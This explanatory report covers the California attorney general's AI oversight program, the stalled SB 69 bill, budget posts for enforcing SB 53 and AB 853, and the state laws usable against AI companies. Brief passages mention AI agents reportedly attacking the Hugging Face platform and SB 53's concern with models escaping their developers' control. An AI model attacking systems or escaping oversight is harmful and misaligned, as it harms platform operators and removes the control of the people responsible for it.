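# The California Attorney General's AI Oversight, Accountability and Regulation Program

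## What did California's attorney general announce in February 2026?

The AI oversight, accountability and regulation program is an effort by the California attorney general's office to build its own expertise in artificial intelligence. Almost everything publicly known about it comes from one Reuters story, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Reuters interviewed California attorney general Rob Bonta and his Connecticut counterpart, William Tong, together in San Francisco on 17 February 2026. The story is datelined the same day, and Malaysia's *The Star* carried it on 18 February.

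The program takes up only two sentences of a Reuters story mostly about other things, so "announce" overstates what Bonta did. The story chiefly covers his investigation of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexualized images that its chatbot Grok produced. Bonta also warned against giving Congress sole authority over AI, and said California had told OpenAI of its "ongoing interest" in the safety of the company's products. Tong called harm from AI and social media "the consumer protection fight of our time", but Reuters quoted nothing from him about the California program.

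### Bonta's words and other people's

Bonta told Reuters that he was "beefing up" his staff's knowledge of AI by means of an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". Those two phrases are the only words about the program quoted directly from him. His statement didn't include a budget, headcount, director or start date.

It is also unclear whether the program was new. Reuters first wrote that Bonta was "building" a program, but later in the article it said the office was adding expertise *through* a program, which suggests that one already existed. The effort to hire specialists began before the interview. Three months earlier, Jenner & Block lawyers Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) told clients in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta had recently announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Those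 hires may be part of the program, but neither Bonta nor Reuters made the connection.

The reporters called it an "artificial intelligence accountability program", and the word "unit" appears only in the headline. A unit suggests a standing group of people with someone in charge, whereas a program could be as modest as a hiring plan spread across existing sections of the office. Reprints of the Reuters text also differ on which words are Bonta's. Hong Kong's *The Standard* directly quotes him calling sexually explicit or suicide-coaching chatbots unacceptable, while *The Star* presents the same sentence as a paraphrase.

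Later summaries made several claims that are not in the interview. Within a day, Ho (2026) wrote in *California Just Built an AI Enforcement Unit* that the program had "investigators, legal staff, and subpoena power" and that Tong joined "the announcement". The website Dear Hueman called the program "a permanent prosecutorial unit" and described the xAI inquiry as its first investigation. GMT8 Press' *California establishes Artificial Intelligence Oversight Department to advance xAI investigation* (2026) called it a department. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, but that power belongs to his office and does not depend on the program.

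Bonta announced a formal investigation of xAI on 14 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). He sent the company a cease-and-desist letter (a formal demand to stop, not a court order) on 16 January, the date of the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Both came a month before Bonta named the program. Ho also reversed the order of these events, describing the investigation as an escalation that followed the letter.

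### What the office itself has published

As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have issued a press release, web page or order creating the program. The website of the California Department of Justice, which Bonta runs, lists eleven current priorities in its menus, including housing, gun violence prevention, immigration and children's rights, but not AI. The weekly newsletter that the department sent just before the interview did not mention an AI program either. Of the ten job openings it featured, the closest to a technologist role was software application developer.

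The pattern had not changed nine months later. Bonta opened the California Department of Justice's 22 November newsletter (*Read the California DOJ Weekly Newsletter*, 2026) with his new lawsuit against OpenAI, which he credited to "my office". The lead items in the department's 6 December newsletter were a gambling lawsuit, the death penalty, a hazardous-waste settlement with Amazon and the sharing of Social Security data.

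The office has publicized other new teams. In June 2026 the California Department of Justice introduced an Affordability Response Team with a letter from Bonta, his reasons for forming it, a list of seven issue areas and a promise to cover them in later issues. According to State AG Report, he had earlier launched a Housing Strike Force and created a Racial Justice Bureau. By comparison, the office's silence about the AI program suggests that it may not be a distinct team, or was not yet one. This inference is fairly weak, since an office can hire specialists without announcing it.

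The office also publicizes its work on AI. The California Department of Justice publicized the cease-and-desist letter to xAI on the day Bonta sent it. The department's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) publicized a demand for evidence from OpenAI, and its *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) then publicized the lawsuit. About eight days later, the department's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) opposed the chatbot company's plan to auction its users' private conversations. At a business conference on 30 September, Bonta called the scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority for our office", as quoted in Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026). No known document attributes any investigation or lawsuit to the program, so for now the credit belongs to the attorney general's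 office.

### The attorney general and the California Department of Justice

Every US state has an attorney general, who is roughly the state's lawyer and, in most states, its main enforcer of consumer protection law. California's constitution makes the attorney general the state's chief law officer, with a duty to see that state laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced", as summarized in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025). Voters elect the attorney general in the same elections as the governor, but separately, so the attorney general answers to them and is not a member of the governor's staff.

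Bonta, a Democrat and former state legislator, was appointed to replace Xavier Becerra in March 2021, when Becerra left to run the federal health department. He has since defended the seat in elections, most recently on 3 November 2026, when he beat the Republican Michael Gates. The Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026) gave the early count as 63.6% to 36.4%. Bonta, who named the program, will therefore have another term in which to decide whether to build it.

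The California Department of Justice (California DOJ) is a state agency, separate from the US Department of Justice, with which it is often at odds. It has legal divisions, a law enforcement division and a branch that keeps criminal-justice records. It oversees charities, pursues fraud against Medi-Cal (the state's health program for people on low incomes) and takes consumer complaints. In the week before the Reuters interview, it reported a civil rights investigation into the response to a deadly wildfire, two court orders against the Trump administration and a $2.75 million privacy settlement with Disney.

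AI cases naturally go to the office's consumer protection lawyers. A job notice for their section, on the National Association of Attorneys General website, lists artificial intelligence among the issues they encounter. They conduct in-depth investigations, try cases, handle appeals and draft settlements. So the office was handling AI matters with ordinary legal staff, and Bonta said the program would add to their expertise.

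### Enforcing laws and writing rules

Most of this work is enforcing existing laws against companies that may have broken them. Investigators gather evidence, if necessary with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony that the attorney general can issue before filing a lawsuit. The office may then drop the matter, negotiate a settlement or sue, but it needs a court order to force a company to change its conduct. A 2026 settlement with the dental company Aspen Dental is a typical result. According to the California Department of Justice, the company would pay $2 million in penalties and $300,000 in restitution and accept limits on its conduct. The settlement applies only to Aspen Dental and requires a judge's approval.

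In rulemaking, by contrast, an agency writes general requirements for every business a statute covers, and it can do so only where the legislature has given it the power. California DOJ has that power under some laws, including SB 976, a state law described in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025), which limits addictive feeds and notifications aimed at children and teenagers. The law directs the attorney general to adopt regulations, including on age assurance, or how a company determines whether a user is a minor.

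The office also publishes guidance. In January 2025 it issued two legal advisories on AI, one of them on health care. According to the county association CSAC's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Artificial Intelligence Legal Advisories* (2025), they summarized existing California laws that may apply to companies that develop, sell or use AI. Such advisories explain to businesses how the office interprets the law, but they create no new duties.

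Bonta spoke to Reuters about expertise, and nothing he said suggests that his office will write new AI rules, despite the word "regulation" in the program's name. The program cannot give the office rulemaking power that the legislature has withheld. Reuters added that the legislature was considering a bill to require such a program. The description fits SB 69, although CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025) shows that a committee had held the bill since August 2025.

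### Why an enforcement office wants technologists

The fullest official case for technical staff is the analysis of SB 69 that John Bennett prepared for the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025. Bennett wrote that AI changes faster than the legislature can pass laws, so the attorney general often has to apply older laws to systems their drafters never imagined. New laws add to this work, and he listed a dozen pending bills that touched on the attorney general's role, on subjects including price-fixing by algorithm, automated decisions about people, companion chatbots and deceptive election material. The office might need specialists to enforce all this "uniformly and adequately", as the constitution requires.

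By November, according to Cease and colleagues, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed two of the dozen bills, one on AI in employment decisions and one restricting companion chatbots for minors. But he had also signed a narrower chatbot law and SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). To judge whether a developer had followed its framework, a lawyer would probably need help from someone who knows how these models are built and tested.

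Bennett's argument was about workload, while the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, focused on evidence in its *SB 69 Letter of Support 7.11.25* (2025). It argued that investigators who suspect an AI system discriminates in lending or hiring must understand how the system works before they can know what evidence to collect and how to prove discrimination. Suppose a lender's model turns down one group of applicants more often than another. A subpoena for "all documents about the model" may bring in many emails but miss the records that would settle the question, such as those showing which version of the model was running and what data went into it. The federation cited a finding by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, that technologists strengthen investigations and help analyze algorithms for harm.

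This argument is sensible, but it doesn't show that the staff must be in-house. Bennett wrote only that expertise "may be necessary", and he did not compare permanent employees with outside experts hired case by case. The need also varies with the case. Anyone could see the images at issue in the Grok investigation, and Bonta sent his letter within two days of announcing the investigation. In the OpenAI lawsuit, according to the California Department of Justice's summary, the office alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable environment. Proving that will take people who can say what a sound test environment looks like.

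### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The attorney general's office issues two legal advisories on AI | CSAC |
| 8 July 2025 | An Assembly committee takes up SB 69, the bill on AI expertise | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| 29 August 2025 | A later committee holds SB 69, which goes no further | CalMatters |
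| By 13 November 2025 | Bonta announces plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" | Cease and colleagues |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | National Law Review |
| 14 January 2026 | Bonta announces an investigation of xAI | Bloomberg Law |
| 16 January 2026 | Bonta sends xAI a cease-and-desist letter | California Department of Justice |
| 17 February 2026 | Bonta names the program in an interview | Reuters |
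| August or September 2026 | Bonta announces a formal investigation into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face | California Department of Justice |
| 29 or 30 September 2026 | Bonta serves an investigative subpoena on OpenAI | California Department of Justice |
| 3 November 2026 | Voters re-elect Bonta | Daily Bruin |
| 15 or 16 November 2026 | Bonta sues OpenAI | California Department of Justice |
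| 24 November 2026 | Bonta joins a coalition of 42 attorneys general against the Character.AI sale | California Department of Justice |
| 1 December 2026 | Scheduled date of the Character.AI auction | California Department of Justice |

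## Does the program have a legal mandate, staff and money?

No known statute requires California's attorney general to run an AI program, and the legislature's budget papers from early 2026 contain no request under the program's name. In 2025 the legislature considered SB 69, a bill that would have required such a program, but a committee shelved it after the California Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, estimated the cost at $7 million a year. The department may still get AI staff, because in January 2026 Governor Newsom proposed giving it twelve permanent positions to enforce two specific AI laws. The department had said SB 69 would require more than twice as many.

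### What SB 69 would have required

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced SB 69 in January 2025 as a bill about cars. It dealt with payments under Clean Cars 4 All, a state program that helps people replace high-polluting vehicles. On 23 June he struck out that text and put in a new one about AI expertise. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 69* (2025) would have required the attorney general to:

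- designate a team or office within California DOJ to handle legal and policy issues related to AI;
- recruit or train legal and technical staff with specialized knowledge of AI, machine learning and automated decision systems;
- work with academic institutions, civil rights organizations and technical experts on evidence-based analysis of AI systems;
- work with other state agencies, including the Department of Technology and the Government Operations Agency.

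The bill would also have required the attorney general to send the legislature a public report by 1 July 2027 and every year after that. The report would have covered the department's work under the bill, developments in AI law and policy, and recommendations for further oversight.

These duties were lighter than some descriptions suggested. In his analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, John Bennett wrote that the bill would require a "dedicated office" and the "recruitment and training" of staff. But the bill required only "recruiting *or* training", and it let the attorney general designate an existing team. An office short of money could have complied, at least formally, by training some of its lawyers and giving them new titles. The bill also gave the attorney general no new subpoena power, penalties or authority to write rules. In its *SB 69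 Letter of Support* (2025), the Consumer Federation of America told lawmakers that the bill would provide extra resources for hiring technologists, but the bill didn't appropriate any money.

The yearly report was probably the most useful provision for outsiders, because it would have required the attorney general to describe the program publicly. Bonta has so far done that only in passing.

The full Senate never voted on the AI program. LegiScan's *CA SB69*, a record of the bill's progress, shows that the Senate passed the bill 35–0 on 28 May 2025, almost four weeks before McNerney changed its subject from clean cars to AI. Bennett's analysis prints the 35–0 result at the top, although that vote was on the clean-car version. Only two recorded votes concern the AI text. The Assembly's privacy committee approved it 14–0 on 8 July, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 12–0 a week later,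 recommending it for the consent calendar, a list of bills that lawmakers expect to pass without debate.

Bennett listed three supporters and no opponents. Two of the supporters, the California Electric Transportation Coalition and the Union of Concerned Scientists, may have been backing the earlier clean-car version. The third, an advocacy group called the Transparency Coalition, was certainly backing the AI text. It warned that without internal expertise the department risked "falling behind the private sector".

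### The cost estimate and the suspense file

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Annika Carlson's August 2025 analysis for the committee cited the California DOJ's own cost estimate of $3.8 million in the first fiscal year and $7 million a year after that. The money would pay for 28 positions and for outside consultants to advise the department's AI staff and keep their training up to date.

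California DOJ's plan would have divided the 28 positions among its Public Rights Division (which includes consumer protection), its Criminal Law Division, its Office of General Counsel and its operations staff. If Bonta's program follows a similar plan, that might explain why no AI unit is visible from outside.

Carlson's committee put SB 69 on its "suspense file" on 20 August. California's two appropriations committees use these files to set aside bills with significant costs, then decide on them together at one hearing, when members can weigh them against each other and against the state's finances. The committee held SB 69 at its hearing on 29 August, which stops a bill unless the committee takes it up again, even if no member has ever voted against it.

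SB 69 was one of many California AI bills that stalled in 2025. Lawmakers introduced 47 that year, and only 17 remained after that week's hearings, according to MultiState's *California's AI Bills Face Final Judgment*. Bloomberg Government's *California's AI bills run up against cash-strapped state budget* (2025) had predicted in May that the August hearings would bring cuts to save money. Cost is the most likely reason SB 69 was held, though the legislative history gives no reason. The bill had no registered opposition, and the General Fund, the state's main pool of tax revenue, would have covered its costs.

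Carlson also reported that California DOJ could not implement the bill without an additional appropriation. The department attaches similar conditions to other bills, so this may not mean that the office had no capacity for AI work at all. The California Legislature's *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025), a fiscal analysis of a bill on labeling AI-generated content, includes much the same warning. AB 853 became law anyway. It was much cheaper, at about $1 million or less, and the money would come from a fund of penalties that companies pay.

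Still, the warning is hard to reconcile with the interview. The department had told lawmakers that it needed new money for an AI program, yet six months later Bonta said it had such a program. He may have found a smaller sum within his existing budget or been counting on the positions the governor had just proposed. Either way, the program he described to Reuters was probably more modest than the one in SB 69.

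### Was there a second bill?

The bill that Reuters described as under consideration in February 2026 was probably SB 69. Reuters gave no bill number, but no successor to SB 69 is known.

The reporters may have relied on a bill tracker. CalMatters listed SB 69 as "In Progress" in January 2026, and LegiScan still listed it as pending before the Appropriations Committee that September. But CARB, the state's air pollution regulator, had followed the bill since it dealt with clean cars, and its *Senate Bill 69 (McNerney, Jerry), Artificial Intelligence Program* (2025) marks it "Dead".

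Both labels are defensible because California's legislature works in two-year sessions, and a bill that a committee holds in the first year can stay formally alive through the second. But LegiScan shows no action on SB 69 after August 2025, and the session has since ended. A statute for the program would now require a new bill.

### The search for an AI expert and technologists

The best evidence that Bonta was trying to hire an AI expert and technologists is the November 2025 client alert from Cease and colleagues, who linked the plan to "an expected increased focus" on enforcing California's recent AI laws. They did not say when or where he had announced it. The original announcement has not surfaced, nor has a job posting for either role or the name of anyone hired. The evidence is therefore secondhand, though lawyers who advise companies on California enforcement have good reason to report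 such plans accurately.

On 11 March 2026, three weeks after the interview, the office's Consumer Protection Section advertised on the NAAG website for "technology lawyers" to handle "cutting-edge investigations". The jobs were for experienced lawyers, at a grade whose holders may lead other attorneys and take cases likely to reach the highest courts. The recruitment fits Bonta's remark about "beefing up" expertise, but the notice lists no technical qualifications.

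The California Department of Justice's *Current DAG Vacancies* (2026), a 21 August list of openings for deputy attorneys general and other legal staff, had 19 entries. None was in consumer protection, and none mentioned AI. A list of legal jobs would not include technologists, and the department may have filled its technology posts by then.

### Which part of the department handles AI cases?

The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), from early March, describes the department's formal structure, where a separate AI section would probably appear. The Division of Public Rights has twelve sections, including Antitrust, Civil Rights Enforcement, Consumer Protection and Corporate Fraud. The Division of Criminal Law has four, including one for cybercrime. Neither division has a section for AI.

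The California Department of Justice's statements about its biggest AI case are less specific. In September 2026 the department described the OpenAI investigation as its own and said it was also continuing to monitor the AI industry's compliance with California law. That monitoring is the closest match in the public record to the "oversight" in the program's name, though it is unclear which staff do it. When the lawsuit followed in November, the department credited the filing to Bonta, as attorneys general's offices usually do.

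For now, the job notice is the strongest public clue to who does this work, and it points to the Consumer Protection Section. Other sections may well have contributed to the OpenAI case, since it also concerns cybersecurity incidents. The names of the lawyers on the OpenAI complaint and of whoever signed the January letter to xAI would be a better guide than any description of the program.

### AI posts in the 2026–27 budget

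California's governor proposes a budget each January and revises it in May, and the legislature passes a final version in June. For the fiscal year beginning in July 2026, Newsom proposed $1.3 billion and 6,093 positions for California DOJ. That was 11 positions fewer than the year before, according to *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's fiscal adviser. The 28 positions in the SB 69 estimate would have been about 0.5% of that workforce, and $7 million is about 0.5% of the proposed budget. But the office warned that the state's deficits left no capacity for new ongoing commitments, so even a small new team had to compete with existing services for money.

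The January proposal did include 12 AI positions, each tied to a law that the legislature had already passed. The April *Hearing Agenda* (2026) of the Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6 on Public Safety describes the two requests. Eight positions were for SB 53, the law on the most capable AI models. These staff would review whistleblower complaints, report on them to the legislature each year and enforce the law, which only the attorney general can do. The other four were for AB 853, which requires companies to disclose when AI has created or altered digital content. California DOJ told the subcommittee that it "currently lacks the legal and technical resources" to check those disclosures and investigate deceptive practices at the scale the law requires.

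This statement is better evidence of a shortage than the department's warning about SB 69, because here the department named particular tasks. The statement also came two months after the interview, so the department thought that whatever Bonta had added by then did not cover AI labeling.

| Request | Positions | First-year cost | Later years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI program under SB 69 (bill held) | 28 | $3.8 million | $7 million a year | Assembly Appropriations Committee |
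| Enforcing SB 53, on frontier AI | 8 | $2.2 million | $2.1 million a year | Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6 on Public Safety |
| Enforcing AB 853, on AI labeling | 4 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million a year | Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6 on Public Safety |
| Enforcing AB 56, on social media warnings | 2 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million a year | Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6 on Public Safety |

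The two AI requests total twelve positions and about $3.4 million in the first year. That cost is close to the first-year figure for SB 69, but it would then stay flat instead of doubling as SB 69's would.

The agendas do not break the twelve AI posts down by job, so it is unclear how many would go to technologists. Two other requests in the same budget, for enforcing rules on pharmacy middlemen and for online gambling cases, each consisted of two lawyers and a legal secretary. The department seems to rely on outsiders for technical knowledge. It expected to spend $250,000 on consultants for SB 53. It also planned to spend $150,000 a year on expert witnesses with computer science backgrounds for the social media law, who might charge $500 to $1,000 an hour. Hiring experts by the hour makes sense if cases are rare, but it would not give Bonta the in-house knowledge he spoke of.

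Staff of both budget subcommittees recommended delaying a decision on the requests. It is unclear whether the final budget funded all twelve posts. The California State Budget's *General Government and Statewide Issues* (2026) does include $1.6 million for technology enforcement by a separate regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, to handle complaints, investigations and a law on data brokers.

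Another weakness of the AB 853 posts is that their money would come from the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which the state has been borrowing from to support the General Fund, taking $280 million over two years. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's agenda projected that the fund's balance would drop from $216 million in 2024–25 to $1.9 million in 2026–27, with repayment scheduled for around 2027–28. The fund collects penalties from cases under California's general ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so large settlements with technology companies would help refill it.

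The California Department of Justice's antitrust request shows that it can ask for many new staff when a subject is urgent. *Calif. DOJ wants to add 16 limited-term positions to antitrust staff* (Eichelberger, 2026) reported that the department sought $4.1 million in the May revision for 16 temporary posts, rising to 34 posts and $8.6 million the following year, citing a decline in federal antitrust enforcement. By 19 June the department was advertising limited-term antitrust jobs, though its vacancy list did not tie them to this request. At its peak the antitrust expansion would be larger than the whole SB 69 program, so tight budgets alone don't explain why no comparable request for a general AI team has appeared. The department may have decided that posts for individual AI laws were easier to win, or that it did not need a general team.

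### What the attorney general can do without a statute

The attorney general can investigate and sue with or without the program, so the lack of a statute has limited effect on enforcement. He also needs no special law to hire specialists, move lawyers between sections, retain consultants or tell staff to watch a particular industry, provided he stays within his budget. SB 69 would not have added to his powers in court.

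The Attorney General can't spend money that the legislature has not appropriated, or use the program to impose new duties on AI companies. He also doesn't have to keep the program going, give it a minimum staff or report on it. SB 69 would have required a team and a yearly report, but the legislature could still have left the team unfunded, and a later legislature could have repealed the law.

An attorney general can build up a large operation without a law like SB 69, as Bonta has done with his lawsuits against the Trump administration, but its funding can change. The department filed more than 50 such suits in about a year, and the 2025 budget gave it $14.2 million and 44 positions for the work. Newsom's January 2026 proposal would add $10 million a year, but it would also end, in June 2029, funding that the 2025 budget had made ongoing. Funding for an AI program that existed only as a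 budget item could be given an end date too.

Posts for SB 53 and AB 853 would be more secure, since Newsom proposed them as permanent and the work will exist for as long as the laws do. Any attorney general will have to receive whistleblower reports under SB 53 and tell the legislature about them. But each attorney general can still choose how hard to pursue AI companies, and one with other priorities could assign all twelve people to paperwork.

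That choice will stay with Bonta for now. He was re-elected in November 2026 to a term that runs until January 2031, his last as attorney general under California's two-term limit. The next governor's first budget proposal, due in January 2027, will be an early chance for Bonta to request funding for the program by name.

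## Which laws can the attorney general use against AI companies?

Most of the laws that California's attorney general can use against AI companies were written long before chatbots existed. The broadest is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which covers almost every business in the state and lets the attorney general sue them for breaking nearly any other law. Since 2024 the legislature has added several statutes specifically about AI, some much stronger than others. SB 53, which covers the most capable models, carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while AB 2013, which covers training data, has no penalty of its own.

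### The Unfair Competition Law

The UCL bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The attorney general has to prove only one of the three, which lawyers call "prongs".

Under the unlawful prong of the UCL, a court can treat a company's violation of another law in the course of business as a violation of the UCL as well. The other law can be federal, state or local, and it doesn't need to set a penalty or let anyone sue. For example, if a developer fails to publish the summary of training data that AB 2013 requires, the attorney general could argue that the failure is an unlawful business practice and seek UCL penalties.

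The UCL's unfair prong is the hardest to predict, because California courts have not settled on one test for consumer cases. Some judges weigh the harm to consumers against the company's reasons for the practice. Others ask whether the practice conflicts with a policy already established by a statute, a regulation or the constitution. An attorney general might use this prong when a chatbot causes harm that no statute mentions, and the company would probably argue that it had no warning the conduct was illegal. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999) that plaintiffs can't use the UCL to challenge conduct the legislature has specifically permitted.

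"Fraudulent" has a broader meaning under California's Unfair Competition Law than in ordinary fraud cases. The attorney general must show that a practice is likely to deceive the public, but does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer believed the claim and lost money. This makes the law well suited to cases about marketing that overstates how safe or accurate an AI product is.

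A court can order a company to stop the practice (an injunction) and to return money it took from customers (restitution). It can also impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, which only public prosecutors can seek. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that a judge decides these cases without a jury, even when the state asks for large penalties.

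A single $2,500 penalty means little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the outcome depends on how the judge counts violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the attorney general had sued over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge counted about 275,000 violations of the UCL and the state's false advertising law and imposed $1,250 for each, for a total of $344 million. An appeals court cut the total to $302 million because the state had not proved what sales staff said in conversation. If a judge counted one violation for each of a million Californian users of a chatbot, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. But judges must consider the seriousness and duration of the conduct and the company's assets, and they often set penalties far below the maximum.

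### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an interference with a right that a community shares. California's Civil Code definition includes anything "injurious to health" that affects a considerable number of people at the same time. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang, the California Supreme Court held that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. The state must also prove that the defendant created or helped create the nuisance, and that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

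That is difficult against a company that sells a product, since the harm usually happens later, when other people have the product. The leading California precedent is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), in which ten cities and counties sued paint companies over lead paint in homes. The appeals court held the companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous. Making and selling the paint, or failing to warn about it, would not have been enough. The court also found that the community had a shared interest in housing that does not poison children, rejecting the companies' argument that lead in private houses did not interfere with any public right.

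The usual remedy is abatement, which means the responsible party ends the nuisance or pays to end it. The trial judge in *ConAgra* ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead. The appeals court limited the fund to homes built before 1951, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, none of which was compensation for children harmed by the lead.

If courts apply *ConAgra* to AI, the attorney general will probably need evidence that a company promoted a use it knew to be dangerous. Internal test results and marketing plans would matter more than the number of people hurt, and a developer whose general-purpose model was misused by strangers would have a fairly good defense. Causation would also be hard to prove. In 2021 an Orange County judge rejected nuisance claims by three counties and the city of Oakland against opioid manufacturers, finding no proof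 that misleading marketing had led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. A state that blamed a chatbot for a rise in self-harm would similarly have to address other possible causes in users' lives.

### Investigative subpoenas

The company holds most of the evidence for such a case, so the attorney general may need an investigative subpoena to get it. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments investigate matters within their jurisdiction, subpoena documents and testimony, and require written answers to questions.

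The attorney general can investigate a company without strong grounds for suspicion. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate just to make sure nobody is breaking the law. The court required that the agency have authority to make the inquiry, that the demand not be too vague, and that the information be reasonably relevant.

A company that objects to a subpoena will usually start by negotiating over dates, search terms and the protection of trade secrets. It can withhold communications with its lawyers. If it refuses to hand over the rest, the attorney general has to ask a superior court to order compliance, and can't seize the documents or impose a fine. The company can then argue in court that the subpoena fails one of the *Brovelli* conditions. It risks contempt if it ignores a court order, but not if it only ignores the subpoena.

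A company can delay an investigation by resisting it, but resistance also tends to make the investigation public. In November 2019 Bonta's predecessor, Xavier Becerra, asked a San Francisco court to order Facebook to comply with subpoenas about its privacy practices. Until then he had not publicly confirmed the investigation, which had begun about 18 months earlier.

### False advertising, civil rights and privacy

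The attorney general's two January 2025 advisories, one general and one on health care, explain how his office interprets other existing laws. "The fifth-largest economy in the world is not the wild west," Bonta said when he issued them, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance* (2025). He made the comparison again when he sued OpenAI 22 months later.

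On advertising, the general advisory warned companies not to claim that an AI system has abilities it lacks, or that it is accurate or free of bias if they have no basis for saying so. It also warned them not to present a service as fully automated when people do part of the work, or to claim that people do work that AI does. The false advertising law covers statements that a company knows or should know are misleading. It carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, which a court can add to the UCL penalty for the same conduct, as in *Johnson & Johnson*.

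The office relies on two main statutes to address discrimination. The Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate against customers, and the Fair Employment and Housing Act covers jobs and housing. A screening tool can violate the Fair Employment and Housing Act because of its effects, even if nobody intended to exclude a particular group. The Unruh Act generally requires intent, so it would be harder to use against a model that picked up a bias from its training data.

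The privacy laws apply to the data that goes into a model and to the data a product collects from its users. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people rights over the personal information that businesses hold about them. Another law requires consent to record confidential conversations, which can apply to AI tools that listen to customer calls. A third protects medical information, and the health care advisory reminded developers that it applies to patient data they use for training.

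The health care advisory is the more concrete of the two. It describes uses of AI that may be illegal, such as overriding a doctor's judgment to deny a patient treatment, or double-booking an appointment because software predicts that this type of patient won't turn up.

The most ambitious claim in the general advisory is that a business may be liable for supplying an AI product if it knows, or should know, that customers will use the product to break the law. McDermott Will & Schulte's *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories* (2025) says the advisories show Bonta's "willingness to push the limits" of existing law. That seems fair, since "should know" is a much lower standard than the actual knowledge that the court required in *ConAgra*. A court would not have to accept the office's view.

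### The AI statutes

The table compares five statutes about AI or algorithms. It leaves out AB 621, on deepfake pornography, and the laws on companion chatbots.

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | Who may sue | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish reports on new models; report serious incidents | Attorney general only, for penalties | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
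| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Publish a summary of the training data | The law names no one; the attorney general can probably use the UCL | None of its own; $2,500 per violation under the UCL | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 942, as amended by AB 853 and SB 1000 | Makers of public generative AI systems, and later large platforms, model-hosting sites and device makers | Embed hidden labels in images, video and audio; offer a free tool that reads them | Attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation | 2 August 2026, with further duties in 2027 and 2028 |
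| AB 489 | Developers and deployers of AI systems | Do not imply that a licensed clinician is giving the advice or care | Health licensing boards; the attorney general can probably use the UCL | Depends on the licensing law | 1 January 2026 |
| AB 325 | Anyone who uses or distributes a pricing algorithm shared by two or more businesses | Do not use it to fix prices or coerce others into following its prices | Attorney general, district attorneys and injured parties | $1 million per violation in civil penalties; criminal fines of up to $6 million for companies | 1 January 2026 |

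#### SB 53 and the most capable models

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the statute, shows that most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

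A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

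The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The last ground is the most unusual, because each company writes the rules that the state will enforce against it. The framework has to address ten topics, including cybersecurity and the risks of using a model inside the company, but the statute sets no minimum level of safety. The state will therefore find it harder to enforce vague promises than precise ones.

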